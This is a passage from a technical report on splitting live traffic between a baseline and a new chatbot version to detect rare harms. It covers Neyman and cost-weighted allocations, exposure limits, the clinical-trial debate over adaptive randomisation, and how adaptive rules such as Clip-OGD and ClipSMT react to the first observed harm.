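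One reason is that a test's power depends on two variances. The first is the variance the estimated difference would have if the versions were equally harmful, which affects the threshold above which the developer raises an alarm. The second is the variance of the estimate around the true difference, and the Neyman allocation minimises only this one.

The effect is clearest in the score test, which sets its threshold by pooling both groups to estimate one common harm rate. With a share s on the new version, the pooled rate is sp1 + (1 − s)p0, and for rare harms the variance behind the threshold is

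(sp1 + (1 − s)p0)/(s(1 − s)N) = (p1/(1 − s) + p0/s)/N.

This is the ordinary variance formula with p1 and p0 swapped, so the split that minimises it is the mirror image of the Neyman allocation. Pin, Villar and Rosenberger (2025) derived this rule in *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses*. In the running example, sending 41% of traffic to the new version keeps the threshold low, sending 59% keeps the scatter around the true difference low, and the best compromise is about 49%.

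The next table compares the score test with the Wald test, which estimates the two harm rates separately and was used for the sample sizes above. All entries use the normal approximation, a 5% one-sided error rate and 90% power.

| Share to the new version | Conversations needed, Wald test | Conversations needed, score test | Expected excess harms, score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.4% (mirror image) | 560,000 | 525,000 | 22 |
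| 50% | 514,000 | 514,000 | 26 |
| 58.6% (Neyman allocation) | 499,000 | 533,000 | 31 |

With the score test, the Neyman allocation needs more conversations than a balanced split and causes about a fifth more excess harms. A split that swaps the two versions' Neyman shares needs 2% more conversations than a balanced split but causes 15% fewer excess harms.

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott object to the normal approximation because, in a large experiment with a fixed difference between the rates, the chance of missing that difference is smaller than the approximation's error in estimating it. They compared splits in two other ways. In the first, the two rates move closer together as the experiment grows, so their variances become equal and the best split is exactly 50%. In the second, the rates stay fixed and the best split is the one that makes the chance of a miss shrink fastest as the experiment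 grows.

Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023), in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing*, give a formula for this speed. For rare harms, the chance of picking the wrong version as the more harmful one shrinks roughly like

exp(−N × p0 × (1 − s + sr − r^s)).

At r = 2, the exponent is largest when the new version gets 53% of the traffic. Azriel and colleagues obtained the same share for Poisson counts with means of 1 and 2, and counts of rare harms are approximately Poisson. The 53% split needs 0.3% fewer conversations than a balanced split to reach the same exponent, while the Neyman allocation needs 1% more. At r = 10, the best share is 59%, which needs 3% fewer conversations than a balanced split, while the Neyman allocation needs 12% more.

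The best share stays near one half because an extra conversation in either group reduces the developer's risk of picking the wrong version by about the same amount. To make that mistake, the developer has to observe an unusually low rate for the new version and an unusually high one for the baseline, which is most likely to happen with both near 14 per 100,000. At a shared rate, the two versions have the same variance.

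Exact calculations support the theory, although the differences are small. For trials of 200 patients with success rates 20 percentage points apart, Azriel and colleagues found that no split was consistently better. With 500 patients, the balanced split usually had more power than the Neyman allocation.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for picking the right version at the end of a very long experiment, no rule that adapts the split along the way can match an equal split for every pair of rates and beat it for some. An adaptive rule may still reduce the variance of the estimated difference, which the theorem does not cover. In *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) concluded that equal sampling is not quite optimal but is advisable in practice when outcomes are yes/no and the experiment stops once the evidence is strong enough.

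### False alarms when the split follows the data

Adaptive versions of the Neyman allocation can also appear to have more power than they do. Pin, Villar and Rosenberger simulated trials of 50 patients in which both treatments succeeded 20% of the time. When an adaptive rule began targeting the Neyman allocation after assigning just two patients to each treatment, a Wald test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% wrongly found a difference in 82% of trials. With equal assignment, it did so in 6%.

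Much of this comes from early runs of identical outcomes. If the first few patients on one treatment all fail, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the rule assigns few further patients to that treatment and the test treats its success rate as certain. When the rule returned to equal assignment whenever an estimated variance was zero, false alarms at this success rate fell to about 8% and most of the imbalance between the groups disappeared.

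A larger trial does not necessarily solve the problem. The same paper simulated a trial of 1,502 patients, based on a real one with bad-outcome rates of 5.9% and 0.9%. With the same minimal start, the adaptive Neyman rule had a false-alarm rate of 96%. Long runs of identical verdicts are normal when harms are rare. In the running example, about 90% of groups of 1,000 baseline conversations contain no harm.

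Exact tests avoid the false alarms by calculating probabilities for the design in use instead of relying on a normal approximation. In *A computational method for type I error rate control*, Baas, Pin and colleagues (2025) found that most of the apparent gain in power disappeared with exact tests. They compared the best exact test for the adaptive Neyman rule with the best one for equal assignment. The adaptive rule's largest gain was about 2 percentage points with 50 patients and 0.3 points with 250. Its losses were larger, about 20 points with 50 patients and 10 with 250, when one treatment's success rate was only 1%. This case is the closest to rare harms, but that treatment group would have only one or two of the rare events, compared with dozens in the running example.

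### Outcomes with a larger gain

The Neyman allocation is much more useful when the two versions' outcomes have very different spreads. In an example from Dai and colleagues, one treatment's root-mean-square outcome (the square root of the average squared outcome) is four times the other's, and the Neyman allocation reduces the variance to 0.47 of its value under a balanced split. If the experimenter had guessed wrong about which treatment was more variable, and so given the more variable one only a quarter of the subjects, the variance would be about six times as large as under the Neyman allocation.

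The ratio of 0.47 depends on which sources of randomness the variance includes. Dai and colleagues treat the subjects and their potential outcomes as fixed, so the only randomness is in who gets which treatment, and the example assumes that the two outcomes are uncorrelated. The formula used for the running example also includes the randomness in which conversations arrive, and no split can reduce that part. Adding it to both variances raises the ratio to 0.74, still a saving of 26%.

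For yes/no harms, one version's standard deviation would be four times the other's only if its harm rate were 16 times as high. With severity scores, a much smaller difference in harm rates can produce the same gap. In the earlier severity example, where a tenth of the new version's harms were severe and counted as 10, the variance of its scores was 218 per 100,000. If the baseline's harms are all ordinary, its variance is only 10 per 100,000, so the new version's standard deviation is about 4.7 times the baseline's. The Neyman allocation then sends the new version 82% of the traffic and reduces the variance of the comparison by 30% relative to an equal split. This gain depends on the new version's harms being more severe. If both versions have the same mix of ordinary and severe harms, the standard deviations differ only by a factor of √2 and the reduction is only 3%.

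The gain is also larger when harms are concentrated in a few users, though by less. In the earlier example where one user in 1,000 was at risk, the Neyman allocation saves about 8%.

When the spreads differ this much, an unequal split can also raise power substantially. Pin, Baas and colleagues simulated a trial of 350 patients with a continuous outcome, such as a change in blood pressure, whose standard deviation was four times as large under the new treatment. A balanced split had 89.0% power. The Neyman allocation, which gave the new treatment four fifths of the patients, raised this to 96.4%, but giving it two thirds achieved most of the gain, with 95.1% power. Giving it only one third reduced power to 76.2%. In their cancer trial with a yes/no outcome, moving from a balanced split to two thirds raised power only from 80.0% to 81.5%.

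## Choosing the split when exposure is costly or capped

The Neyman allocation gives every conversation the same weight, but a developer worried about harm would be more eager to avoid a conversation on the new version than one on the baseline. Statisticians have a standard way to include such differences when choosing the split. For rare harms, the resulting split depends mostly on which harms the developer counts against the experiment.

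### The cost-weighted rule

Suppose a conversation costs c1 on the new version and c0 on the baseline, in any unit the developer cares about. The developer wants the cheapest experiment whose estimated difference has a chosen variance V. With n1 conversations on the new version and n0 on the baseline, the task is to minimise

c1n1 + c0n0, subject to σ1²/n1 + σ0²/n0 = V.

One more conversation on the new version lowers the variance by about σ1²/n1² and costs c1, so each unit of cost buys a reduction of σ1²/(c1n1²). On the baseline, it buys σ0²/(c0n0²). If one of these were larger, the developer could save by moving some of the spending to that version. In the cheapest experiment they are therefore equal, which gives

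n1/n0 = (σ1/σ0)√(c0/c1).

Zhang (2014), in *Response-adaptive randomization*, derives the same rule with a Lagrange multiplier, following a book by Jennison and Turnbull. When the costs are equal, the rule gives the Neyman allocation.

The ratio n1/n0 falls only with the square root of relative cost, so if a conversation on the new version costs 100 times as much, the ratio falls to a tenth of its Neyman value. *So You Want to Run an Experiment, Now What?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2011) points out that a difference in cost changes the group sizes exactly as a difference in variance does. Quadrupling the cost of a conversation has the same effect on the split as halving the standard deviation of its outcome.

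*You can learn a lot from a simple simulation* (2025) gives the extreme example of a population of 10,000 with a budget to treat only 100. The other 9,900 become the control group. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, using all 9,900 as controls instead of just 100 almost halves the variance of the estimated difference between the groups. A live service is in much the same position because most of its users are already talking to the baseline.

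### Counting every harm in the experiment

One way to set the costs is to count every harm that occurs during the experiment, whichever version causes it. A conversation then costs p1 on the new version and p0 on the baseline. Substituting these into the rule, with σ = √(p(1 − p)), gives

n1/n0 = √((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

When harms are rare, the harm rates barely affect the best split, because two effects almost exactly cancel. The more harmful version has noisier outcomes, which is a reason to give it more traffic, but its conversations are also more likely to cause harm, which is a reason to give it less. In the running example, the best share for the new version is 49.999%.

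This is the failure-minimising rule that Rosenberger and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2001, known as RSIHR after the authors' initials. It assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of the success rates. If 64% of patients recover on one treatment and 16% on the other, the better treatment gets two thirds of the patients. If a success is a harmless conversation, both rates are almost 100%, so their square roots are nearly equal and the split is close to even.

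For a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, a balanced experiment produces about 77 harms across both versions, only slightly fewer than the 79 under the Neyman allocation.

A simulated vaccine trial shows the same pattern when events are uncommon. *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19* (Johnson, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) simulated each design 10,000 times with a vaccine that prevents 70% of illness. Fewer than 3% of participants fell ill. On average, the adaptive version of RSIHR vaccinated 1,083 of 2,147 people, almost exactly half. The adaptive Neyman rule vaccinated 816 of 1,947, because it assigned more people to the placebo, where infections were more common. The Neyman rule's power was 83%, compared with 82% for a balanced design, but fell to 76% when the analysis allowed for infection rates that changed during the epidemic.

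Counting every harm makes sense when people receive either treatment only because of the experiment, but less sense for a chatbot, because users in the baseline group would have talked to the baseline anyway. With 10% of traffic on the new version, an equally powerful experiment would record about 199 harms instead of 77, but 163 of them would come from ordinary baseline service, and fewer users would have used the new version.

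### Counting only excess harms

If the developer counts only excess harms, a baseline conversation adds none (c0 = 0) and a conversation on the new version adds p1 − p0 on average. The best ratio n1/n0 is then zero. No experiment can reach that ratio, so the developer should send the new version the smallest share of traffic that lets the experiment finish in the available time.

The number of conversations on the new version does not fall to zero, however. With the same one-sided error rate and power as before, it is

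n1 = 8.57 × (p1 + p0 × s/(1 − s))/(p1 − p0)²,

where 8.57 is (1.645 + 1.282)². As s shrinks, the term for the baseline's noise disappears, but the new version's own noise remains. In the running example, n1 approaches a floor of about 171,000.

The table shows how long the experiment takes for a service with ten million conversations a day, all of which enter the experiment. All columns except the last use the Wald test.

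| Share to the new version | Total conversations | Conversations on the new version | Expected excess harms | Duration | Conversations on the new version, score test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 514,000 | 257,000 | 26 | 1.2 hours | 257,000 |
| 20% | 964,000 | 193,000 | 19 | 2.3 hours | 155,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 million | 181,000 | 18 | 4.3 hours | 136,000 |
| 5% | 3.5 million | 176,000 | 18 | 8.4 hours | 127,000 |
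| 1% | 17.2 million | 172,000 | 17 | 41 hours | 121,000 |

Most of the benefit comes from going from 50% to 10%, which avoids about eight excess harms and adds three hours. Going from 10% to 1% avoids about one more and adds a day and a half. For a service with 100,000 conversations a day, the 10% experiment would last 18 days and the 1% experiment almost six months, by which time the developer may well have replaced both versions.

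The score test does better than the Wald test when the new version gets a small share of traffic, because its pooled harm rate is then close to the baseline's low rate. The Wald test uses the new version's own higher rate, which makes it too cautious. With the score test, the minimum exposure is about 120,000 conversations, less than half that of a balanced experiment. The choice of test therefore matters more than any change of share below 10%.

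With the earlier classifier, which catches 90% of harms and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, imperfect verdicts raise the Wald floor from 171,000 to about 1.25 million conversations and the expected excess harms from 17 to 125. Extra baseline traffic cannot reduce the added noise, because it comes from false flags on the new version's conversations. Having people check the flags would protect far more users than cutting the new version's share of traffic from 10% to 1%.

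The cost-weighted rule can also show how small a share is worth waiting for. Suppose the developer would extend the experiment by w conversations to avoid one excess harm. Every conversation then costs one unit of waiting, and those on the new version cost an additional w(p1 − p0), so

c0 = 1 and c1 = 1 + w(p1 − p0).

If avoiding one harm is worth a delay of 100,000 conversations, or about 14 minutes of the large service's traffic, the best share is 30%. The best share falls to 12% if it is worth a million conversations, or 2.4 hours, and to 4% if it is worth a full day. These shares depend on p1 − p0, which the experiment is supposed to measure, so a developer can use them only as a rough guide. They still suggest that someone who insists on 1% either considers avoiding each harm worth well over a day's delay or fears something much worse than a doubling of the harm rate.

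### What an exposure limit leaves to decide

Many developers will not assign a value to harms this way and will instead set a maximum share. The variance of the estimated difference is convex in s, so it falls as s rises to the Neyman share. If the limit is below that share, setting s at the limit gives the lowest permitted variance.

In the running example, the most precise split under a 10% limit therefore gives the new version the full 10% of traffic. The developer doesn't need accurate forecasts of the harm rates to know this, because for rare harms the Neyman share drops below 10% only if the new version's harm rate is less than 1/81 of the baseline's. With a 1% limit, the rate would have to be less than 1/9,801 of the baseline's. Even with a 50% limit, using the full 50% is most precise whenever the new version is more harmful.

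An adaptive allocation rule doesn't help when the limit on exposure is low and fixed. If it works well, it moves to the limit and stays there. But a run of harmless conversations may skew its estimates and push the share below the limit, which makes the comparison less precise. A developer can therefore assign a constant share instead, which is also easier to analyse.

A limit on the number of conversations with the new version has a similar effect. Suppose the developer has a harm budget of ten excess harms and plans for a doubling of the harm rate, which allows 100,000 conversations on the new version. With the same number on the baseline, the chance of detecting the doubling is about 57%. With 900,000 on the baseline, the chance rises to 82% using the score test, and nobody else is exposed to the new version. The best plan is to use the whole allowance on the new version and add baseline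 traffic until time runs out.

A low limit is much more valuable when verdicts are late. In the table, it reduces expected excess harms only from 26 to 17, but those figures assume that verdicts arrive at once and that experiments stop as soon as they have enough data. If the first verdicts take a day, a 50% share puts five million conversations on the new version before any verdict arrives, causing 500 excess harms in the running example. A 1% share causes ten. If the new version's harm rate were 100 times the baseline's, that day would cause about 49,500 excess harms at 50% and 990 at 1%. A developer therefore has good reason to begin with a low limit and raise it as evidence of safety arrives.

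### The dispute over adaptive allocation in clinical trials

Trial statisticians have argued for decades about whether to change the split in response to results, and an early trial did lasting damage to the method's reputation. In 1985, Bartlett and colleagues tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with failing lungs. They drew each infant's treatment from an urn and added balls for whichever treatment was doing better. The one infant who received conventional care died, and the eleven who received ECMO survived. Proschan and Evans (2020), in *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, note that the infant who died was sicker than the others. Zhang blames the small sample and the urn rule's instability, which later designs have reduced.

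The argument resumed in 2011. In *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, Korn and Freidlin simulated trials of a new treatment against a control and found that adapting the split had no benefit over equal assignment. They recommended a fixed 2:1 split if a better chance of getting the new treatment would attract more patients. Yuan and Yin, in a letter titled *On the Usefulness of Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, questioned how general the result was but agreed that fixed ratios would make trials much simpler.

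Another reply, by Zhu, Rosenberger and Hu, missed the journal's four-week deadline and appeared only fifteen years later, in Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), *A historical note*. They mainly objected that Korn and Freidlin had drawn a conclusion about all adaptive procedures after testing only one, by Thall and Wathen. They also insisted on comparing designs at equal power, since a design that spares some patients may need more patients overall. They gave these results for a control treatment that works 20% of the time and a new one that works 35% of the time, with 80% power.

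| Design | Patients needed | Expected treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal assignment | 219 | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 in favour of the new treatment | 240 | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen's adaptive procedure | 218 | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang's adaptive procedure | 210 | 150 |

Hu and Zhang's procedure put 43% of patients on the control, which matches the RSIHR share for these rates. In the simulation it saved nine patients and nine failures compared with equal assignment, whereas by the variance formula a 43:57 split should save only about one patient and three failures. Some of the apparent gain may come from a test that raised too many false alarms, but the letter reports no false-alarm rates. In a commentary published with the letter, Villar makes a similar complaint about Korn and Freidlin's simulations.

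Later work has not settled whether adaptive or equal assignment is better. Lee, Chen and Yin (2012), in *Worth Adapting?*, found that equal assignment generally needs fewer patients and leaves fewer of them without a response, although adaptive designs achieve a higher response rate. Robertson and colleagues concluded in their review that the answer depends on the procedure and on the trial's aims. Giovagnoli's response to that review, *Comment*, considers the arguments on both sides inconclusive. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, report that the method is still less widely used than other adaptive designs.

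The main argument for adaptive allocation, that it reduces treatment failures without losing power, largely does not apply to live comparisons of rare harms. It holds when success rates are 20% and 35%. But when 99.98% and 99.99% of conversations are harmless, RSIHR splits traffic evenly, so it has no advantage over a fixed even split. A developer can reduce excess harms further only by sending more traffic to the baseline, and a fixed share does that as well as an adaptive one.

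Some of the opponents' objections apply fully here. Proschan and Evans worry most about trends over time. In their example, a trial of 20 patients assigns nine of the first ten to the treatment and nine of the last ten to the control, so any change in the patients between the two halves would look like an effect of the treatment. The analyst can compare the groups within each half and average the results, but the variance is then 2.8 times what it would be if each half were split evenly. Harm rates in live traffic also drift, as Williams and colleagues found at OpenAI, so a rule that makes large changes to the split would have the same problem. Keeping the split constant avoids this, even if one version gets only a small share of traffic.

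Other objections matter less for software. Proschan and Evans fear that doctors who guess the next assignment will hold back certain patients, but a program that assigns users at random cannot do this. Korn and Freidlin's case for a 2:1 split depends on attracting volunteers, but a chatbot's users don't have to be recruited. The biggest difference is that controls are easier to find for software. A trial that put only 10% of its patients on the new treatment would need 3.5 times as many patients as a balanced one, more than most trials could enrol. The same change would add three hours to the large chatbot service's comparison.

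Robertson and colleagues also discuss the patient horizon, the people outside a trial whose treatment will depend on its result. When that group is large, a quick answer may do more good than protecting the few people inside the trial. A chatbot experiment has a very large horizon, and delay causes avoidable harm if the new version turns out to be safer. Suppose the developer plans an experiment to detect a doubling of harm, but the new version halves the rate, to 5 per 100,000. During a balanced experiment lasting 1.2 hours, the baseline causes about 13 harms that the new version would have avoided. During the 41-hour experiment with a 1% share, it causes about 850. If the new version had doubled the rate instead, the 1% share would have prevented nine harms compared with the balanced split.

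## Running an adaptive allocation rule on rare harms

If a developer has no reliable forecast of the harm rates, and no low exposure limit determines the traffic split, they can try to learn the best split from the experiment's results. Statisticians have published several rules for this, with proofs that the variance eventually approaches that of the Neyman allocation. Most of the evidence on these rules comes from outcomes that occur often. When harms are rare, thousands of conversations pass before there is useful data for a rule to work with, and the rules respond very differently to the first harm.

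### Two-stage designs and the small-pilot problem

The simplest rule is the two-stage design that Robbins considered. It first splits traffic evenly in a pilot to estimate each version's standard deviation, then uses those estimates to set a Neyman share that stays fixed.

This works badly when the pilot is small. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that with normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, a two-stage design is less precise than an even split whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations lies between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. For a more skewed distribution, the range is 0.49 to 2.22 with a pilot of 20 and 0.64 to 1.61 with a pilot of 50. They also looked at ten completed experiments from a registry of economics trials and found that the two groups'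 standard deviations were often nearly equal, so a small pilot would probably not have helped those researchers. At best, the two-stage design halves the variance, but it can also increase the variance without limit.

The range depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of an outcome's variance comes from rare extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a yes/no harm with a small rate p has a kurtosis of about 1/p, which is 10,000 for the baseline in the running example. A pilot that is large enough for ordinary outcomes is therefore far too small for rare harms.

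The next table applies the two-stage design to the running example. As in Cai and Rafi's version, the developer returns to an even split if either half of the pilot contains no harm.

| Conversations in the pilot | Expected baseline harms in the pilot | Chance of no baseline harm | Average variance after the pilot, compared with a balanced split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.5% higher |
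| 50,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.6% higher |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.6% lower |
| 200,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 1.8% lower |

The pilot needs about 80,000 conversations just to break even, and perfect knowledge of the rates could save at most 2.9%. A balanced experiment needs only about 514,000 conversations to detect the doubling, so a pilot large enough to be useful would take up a substantial part of it.

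Without the return to an even split, the results are much worse, because the formula stops sending traffic to a group with no observed harms. *When and How to Pilot* simulated this version in nine settings based on real field experiments. With pilots of 30 people, the average loss of precision was infinite in six of them.

The same paper proposes a more cautious rule, which calculates a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and puts the midpoints into the Neyman formula. Suppose a pilot of 10,000 conversations produces one harm under the new version and none under the baseline. The simple rule would send all further traffic to the new version. With exact 95% intervals for the two harm rates, the cautious rule would send 57% there. In the paper's simulations, the cautious rule's average loss was never more than 0.09 percentage points above that of an even split.

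For an experiment with n observations, the paper suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3), or 10,000 conversations out of a million. In the running example, such a pilot would contain 1.5 harms on average, and about one in five would contain none. The recommendation protects against the worst case over all bounded outcomes, so it isn't tailored to rare events. A developer who followed it would usually stay close to an even split.

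*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) shows that, for normally distributed outcomes with unequal variances, a two-stage design becomes more accurate than an even split once the experiment is large enough. But this result assumes that the pilot resembles the rest of the experiment. Dai and colleagues proved that if the early subjects are unrepresentative, a two-stage design can keep the wrong split to the end, so that its Neyman regret grows in proportion to the number of subjects.

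### Four rules that keep updating

Rules that update after every outcome can correct an early mistake. In all four rules below, p is the new version's current share of traffic, T is the planned number of conversations, and t is the number so far.

Clip-OGD, the rule of Dai and colleagues, adapts online gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces a cost. The cost here is the charge y(1)²/p + y(0)²/(1 − p) that defines Neyman regret. The rule needs the slope of this charge but sees only one of the two outcomes, so it divides what it sees by the probability of seeing it. For yes/no harms, the update is

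- after a harm by the new version, add η/p³ to the share
- after a harm by the baseline, subtract η/(1 − p)³
- after a harmless conversation, change nothing.

The step size η is 1/√T, where T is the number of conversations in the experiment, so the developer has to choose T in advance. If a step takes the share outside a permitted range, the rule clips it, moving it back to the nearest limit. The range at first contains only 50% and slowly widens. In an experiment of one million conversations, it runs from about 17% to 83% at conversation 10,000 and from about 9% to 91% at the end.

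ClipSMT, short for clipped second moment tracking, comes from Neopane, Ramdas and Singh (2024), in *Logarithmic Neyman Regret for Adaptive Estimation of the Average Treatment Effect*. It recalculates the Neyman share from all the data so far. For harms, this means taking the square root of each version's observed harm rate and setting

p = √p̂1/(√p̂0 + √p̂1),

where p̂0 and p̂1 are the observed rates. It then clips the share to stay at least ½t^(−1/3) away from 0 and 1. This margin is 2.3% at conversation 10,000 and 0.5% at one million. Neopane and colleagues chose the exponent to make their bound on the early, unstable phase as short as possible. They also show that if the margin shrinks exponentially, as in an earlier version of the rule, the share may never reach the right value.

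Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design*, kept Clip-OGD's update but made the steps shrink over time. Their rule, ClipOGD-SC, uses a step size of 1/(2c²t), where c is a lower limit on the size of the outcomes. The developer therefore doesn't have to fix T in advance, and the share settles instead of fluctuating until the end.

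Sigmoid-FTRL, from Chen and colleagues, follows a strategy known as "follow the regularised leader". It chooses the share that would have been best for the data so far, plus a penalty for straying from 50%. Without background information about users, it minimises

A1/p + A0/(1 − p) + √T × Ψ(p).

A1 and A0 are running totals of each version's harms, with each harm divided by the probability of the assignment that produced it. The penalty Ψ rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 1, so the rule needs no clipping. When background information is available, the rule uses regression to predict each outcome and counts squared prediction errors instead of squared outcomes. Noarov and colleagues also study an extension that sets separate traffic shares for different groups of users.

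| Rule | How outcomes arise | Condition that matters most for rare harms | Growth of Neyman regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-OGD | Any fixed sequence | Each version's average squared outcome stays above a positive constant | About √T |
| ClipSMT | Independent draws | Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 | About log T |
| ClipOGD-SC | Any fixed sequence | No conversation has near-zero outcomes under both versions | About log T |
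| Sigmoid-FTRL | Any fixed sequence | Each version's average squared prediction error stays above a positive constant | √T |

### Why the regret rates differ

If conversations are independent draws from an unchanging population, the error in an estimated share after t conversations is about 1/√t. The variance curve is flat near its minimum, so the extra variance attributed to that conversation is proportional to the square of the error, or 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/T is roughly log T, which is ClipSMT's rate.

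A fixed sequence allows the outcomes to arrive in any order. Harms under the new version might be common in the first week and almost absent in the second, and the best single share depends on both weeks together. A rule that has seen only the first week can't tell an unusual stretch from a lasting pattern, however much data it has. Dai and colleagues conjectured that no rule could do better than √T in this setting, and Chen and colleagues later proved such a limit under their own conditions. (They divide regret by the number of subjects, so their paper gives the rate as T^(−1/2).)

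Noarov and colleagues reduce regret to order log T on fixed sequences by also assuming that every conversation has a sizeable outcome under at least one version. Each conversation's contribution to the variance then changes noticeably with the traffic share, so each observation helps to locate the share that minimises the variance. Chen and colleagues call this assumption non-standard.

Harm rates in live traffic drift, so the fixed-sequence guarantees suit a chatbot experiment better, but they are weaker for a given set of conditions. A developer who relies on ClipSMT's faster rate assumes that this week's users and prompts resemble last week's.

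### What the simulations tested

Dai and colleagues tested Clip-OGD on data from 2,961 clients of an Egyptian microfinance organisation, some of whom had been offered a new kind of insurance. The outcome was how much each client invested in equipment. The researchers filled in the unobserved outcomes and enlarged the data set to 14,445 units. Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 units to match the precision of a balanced design, after which it approached the Neyman allocation.

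A two-stage design was about as precise as a balanced one in small samples and never got close to the Neyman allocation. When the researchers swapped the two potential outcomes of the first 100 units, the two-stage design became less precise than a balanced one even in large samples, while Clip-OGD's performance barely changed. This was a harsh test of two-stage designs, however, because the pilot's length was the cube root of the sample size, at most 24 units, so the swap affected every unit in it.

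Neopane and colleagues used yes/no outcomes in nine settings, with 1,000 to 20,000 subjects and 5,000 repetitions each. ClipSMT stayed close to the Neyman allocation and beat both Clip-OGD and a two-stage design. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, again based on the microfinance data, Sigmoid-FTRL had the lowest variance at every sample size. A cruder design that updated its shares and predictions only eight times came second, although its variance didn't converge to the minimum.

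Noarov and colleagues report the tests closest to a comparison of model versions in an appendix. They compared two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the smaller Gemma-2b, on six sets of questions, including medical exam questions, common-sense reasoning and general knowledge. An answer counted as 1 if correct and 0 if not. Both models had answered every question, so the researchers knew both potential outcomes and didn't have to invent any. ClipOGD-SC's shares moved more than Clip-OGD's at first but settled sooner, and its variance and Neyman regret were lower.

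ClipOGD-SC did well in these tests even though they violated its assumption, since questions that both models get wrong have a zero outcome under both. This is encouraging, but correct answers, which give nonzero outcomes, are common in such tests. In the running example, at least 99.97% of conversations would be harmless under both versions and so have a zero outcome under both. Noarov and colleagues also tried artificial data with increasing amounts of noise. At the highest noise level, ClipOGD-SC's regret was still high after tens of thousands of units because some outcomes were so much larger than others.

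### What each rule does after the first harm

When traffic is split equally in the running example, the first harm occurs after about 6,700 conversations on average, and the new version causes it two times out of three. Suppose the new version causes the first harm at conversation 10,000 of a planned million. The table gives each rule's calculated response.

| Rule | New version's share after the first harm | Share after a million conversations |
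|---|---|---|
| Clip-OGD | 50.8% | Usually 55% to 62% |
| ClipSMT | 97.7% | About 59%, or 99.5% if the baseline has still shown no harm |
| ClipOGD-SC, with the step size from its simulations | 50.2% | About 50.5% |
| Sigmoid-FTRL, with the step size from its theory | 50.2% | About 54% |
| Sigmoid-FTRL, with the step size from its simulations | 51.6% | About 57% |

Every rule gives the new version more traffic because it did harm. Clip-OGD's step is 0.001 divided by 0.5³, or 0.008, and a harm by the baseline would undo it. New-version harms are more frequent at first, so the new version's share drifts towards the Neyman allocation's 58.6%, closing half the remaining gap about every 144,000 conversations. It then fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. Under a linear approximation, the average variance over the million conversations is about 0.7%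 above the minimum, compared with 2.9% for a balanced split. Clip-OGD therefore does surprisingly well here, but it needs only about 2% fewer conversations than a balanced split.

The rule's behaviour depends on the scale of the outcomes, because each step is proportional to the outcome squared. If the developer counts a severe harm as 10, as in the earlier severity example, one severe harm produces a step 100 times as large as a harm counted as 1. From a balanced split at conversation 10,000, that step would move the new version's share to the clipping limit of about 83%. The developer would have to reduce the step size to compensate.

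Clip-OGD is also dangerous if the new version is very harmful. If harm occurred in 1% of its conversations, the new version would reach an 80% share of traffic after about 14,000 conversations, or two minutes at the large service. This allocation improves precision, but a developer who cares about users would want to withdraw the version instead.

ClipSMT has the opposite weakness. Once the new version has caused one harm and the baseline none, the formula gives the new version 100% of the traffic, and clipping reduces this to 97.7%. The baseline then handles so few conversations that it may not cause a harm for a very long time. Its chance of causing one at conversation t is p0 × ½t^(−1/3). Summed from this point on, these chances give an expected total of one baseline harm by about conversation 1.6 million. The wait for that first harm varies widely, with a median of about 950,000 conversations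 and a mean of about 2.1 million.

In about 49% of such experiments, the baseline would therefore show no harm during the planned million conversations. By the end, the new version would have handled about 988,000 of them and caused an expected 99 excess harms, twice as many as in a balanced experiment. The variance formula for the inverse-probability-weighted estimator gives a standard error of about 12 per 100,000, which is larger than the difference the developer wants to measure. The rule recovers quickly once the baseline shows a harm. If that happens at the median time, the new version's share of traffic drops to about 61%.

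If the baseline causes the first harm, the misallocation is reversed. ClipSMT cuts the new version's share to 2.3%, and a median of about 350,000 further conversations pass before that version causes a harm. Users are safer, but the developer learns very little about the version under test.

ClipOGD-SC and Sigmoid-FTRL tend to adjust the split too little. The simulations of ClipOGD-SC used a step size of 2/t, which is tiny by the time harms start to arrive, so the split stays practically balanced. Sigmoid-FTRL weighs a few hundred harms against a penalty multiplied by √T, or 1,000. For their simulations, Chen and colleagues made the step size ten times as large, which weakens the penalty by the same factor and brings the final share much closer to 58.6%.

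### Where the guarantees stop helping

A regret rate describes how a rule behaves as T grows without limit. At any realistic T, whether the guarantee is useful depends on the constants, which are very unfavourable when harms are rare.

In the running example, the best fixed split accumulates an expected charge of about 583 over a million conversations, and a balanced split accumulates 600. A developer who keeps the balanced split and ignores every result therefore has a Neyman regret of only about 17. A √T guarantee, even with a constant of 1, would allow a regret of 1,000, at which the variance would be almost three times the minimum.

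The constants in the published bounds are also larger than 1. The constant for Clip-OGD depends exponentially on how small or extreme the outcomes can be. Neopane and colleagues couldn't establish whether this dependence comes from the rule itself or only from the proof, but they found in simulations that Clip-OGD is sensitive to its settings. Chen and colleagues replaced the exponential dependence with a polynomial one. Both proofs treat the average squared outcome as a constant, although for the baseline it is only 1 in 10,000.

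ClipSMT's guarantee begins after an early phase in which clipping may override the formula. Neopane and colleagues bound the length of this phase by

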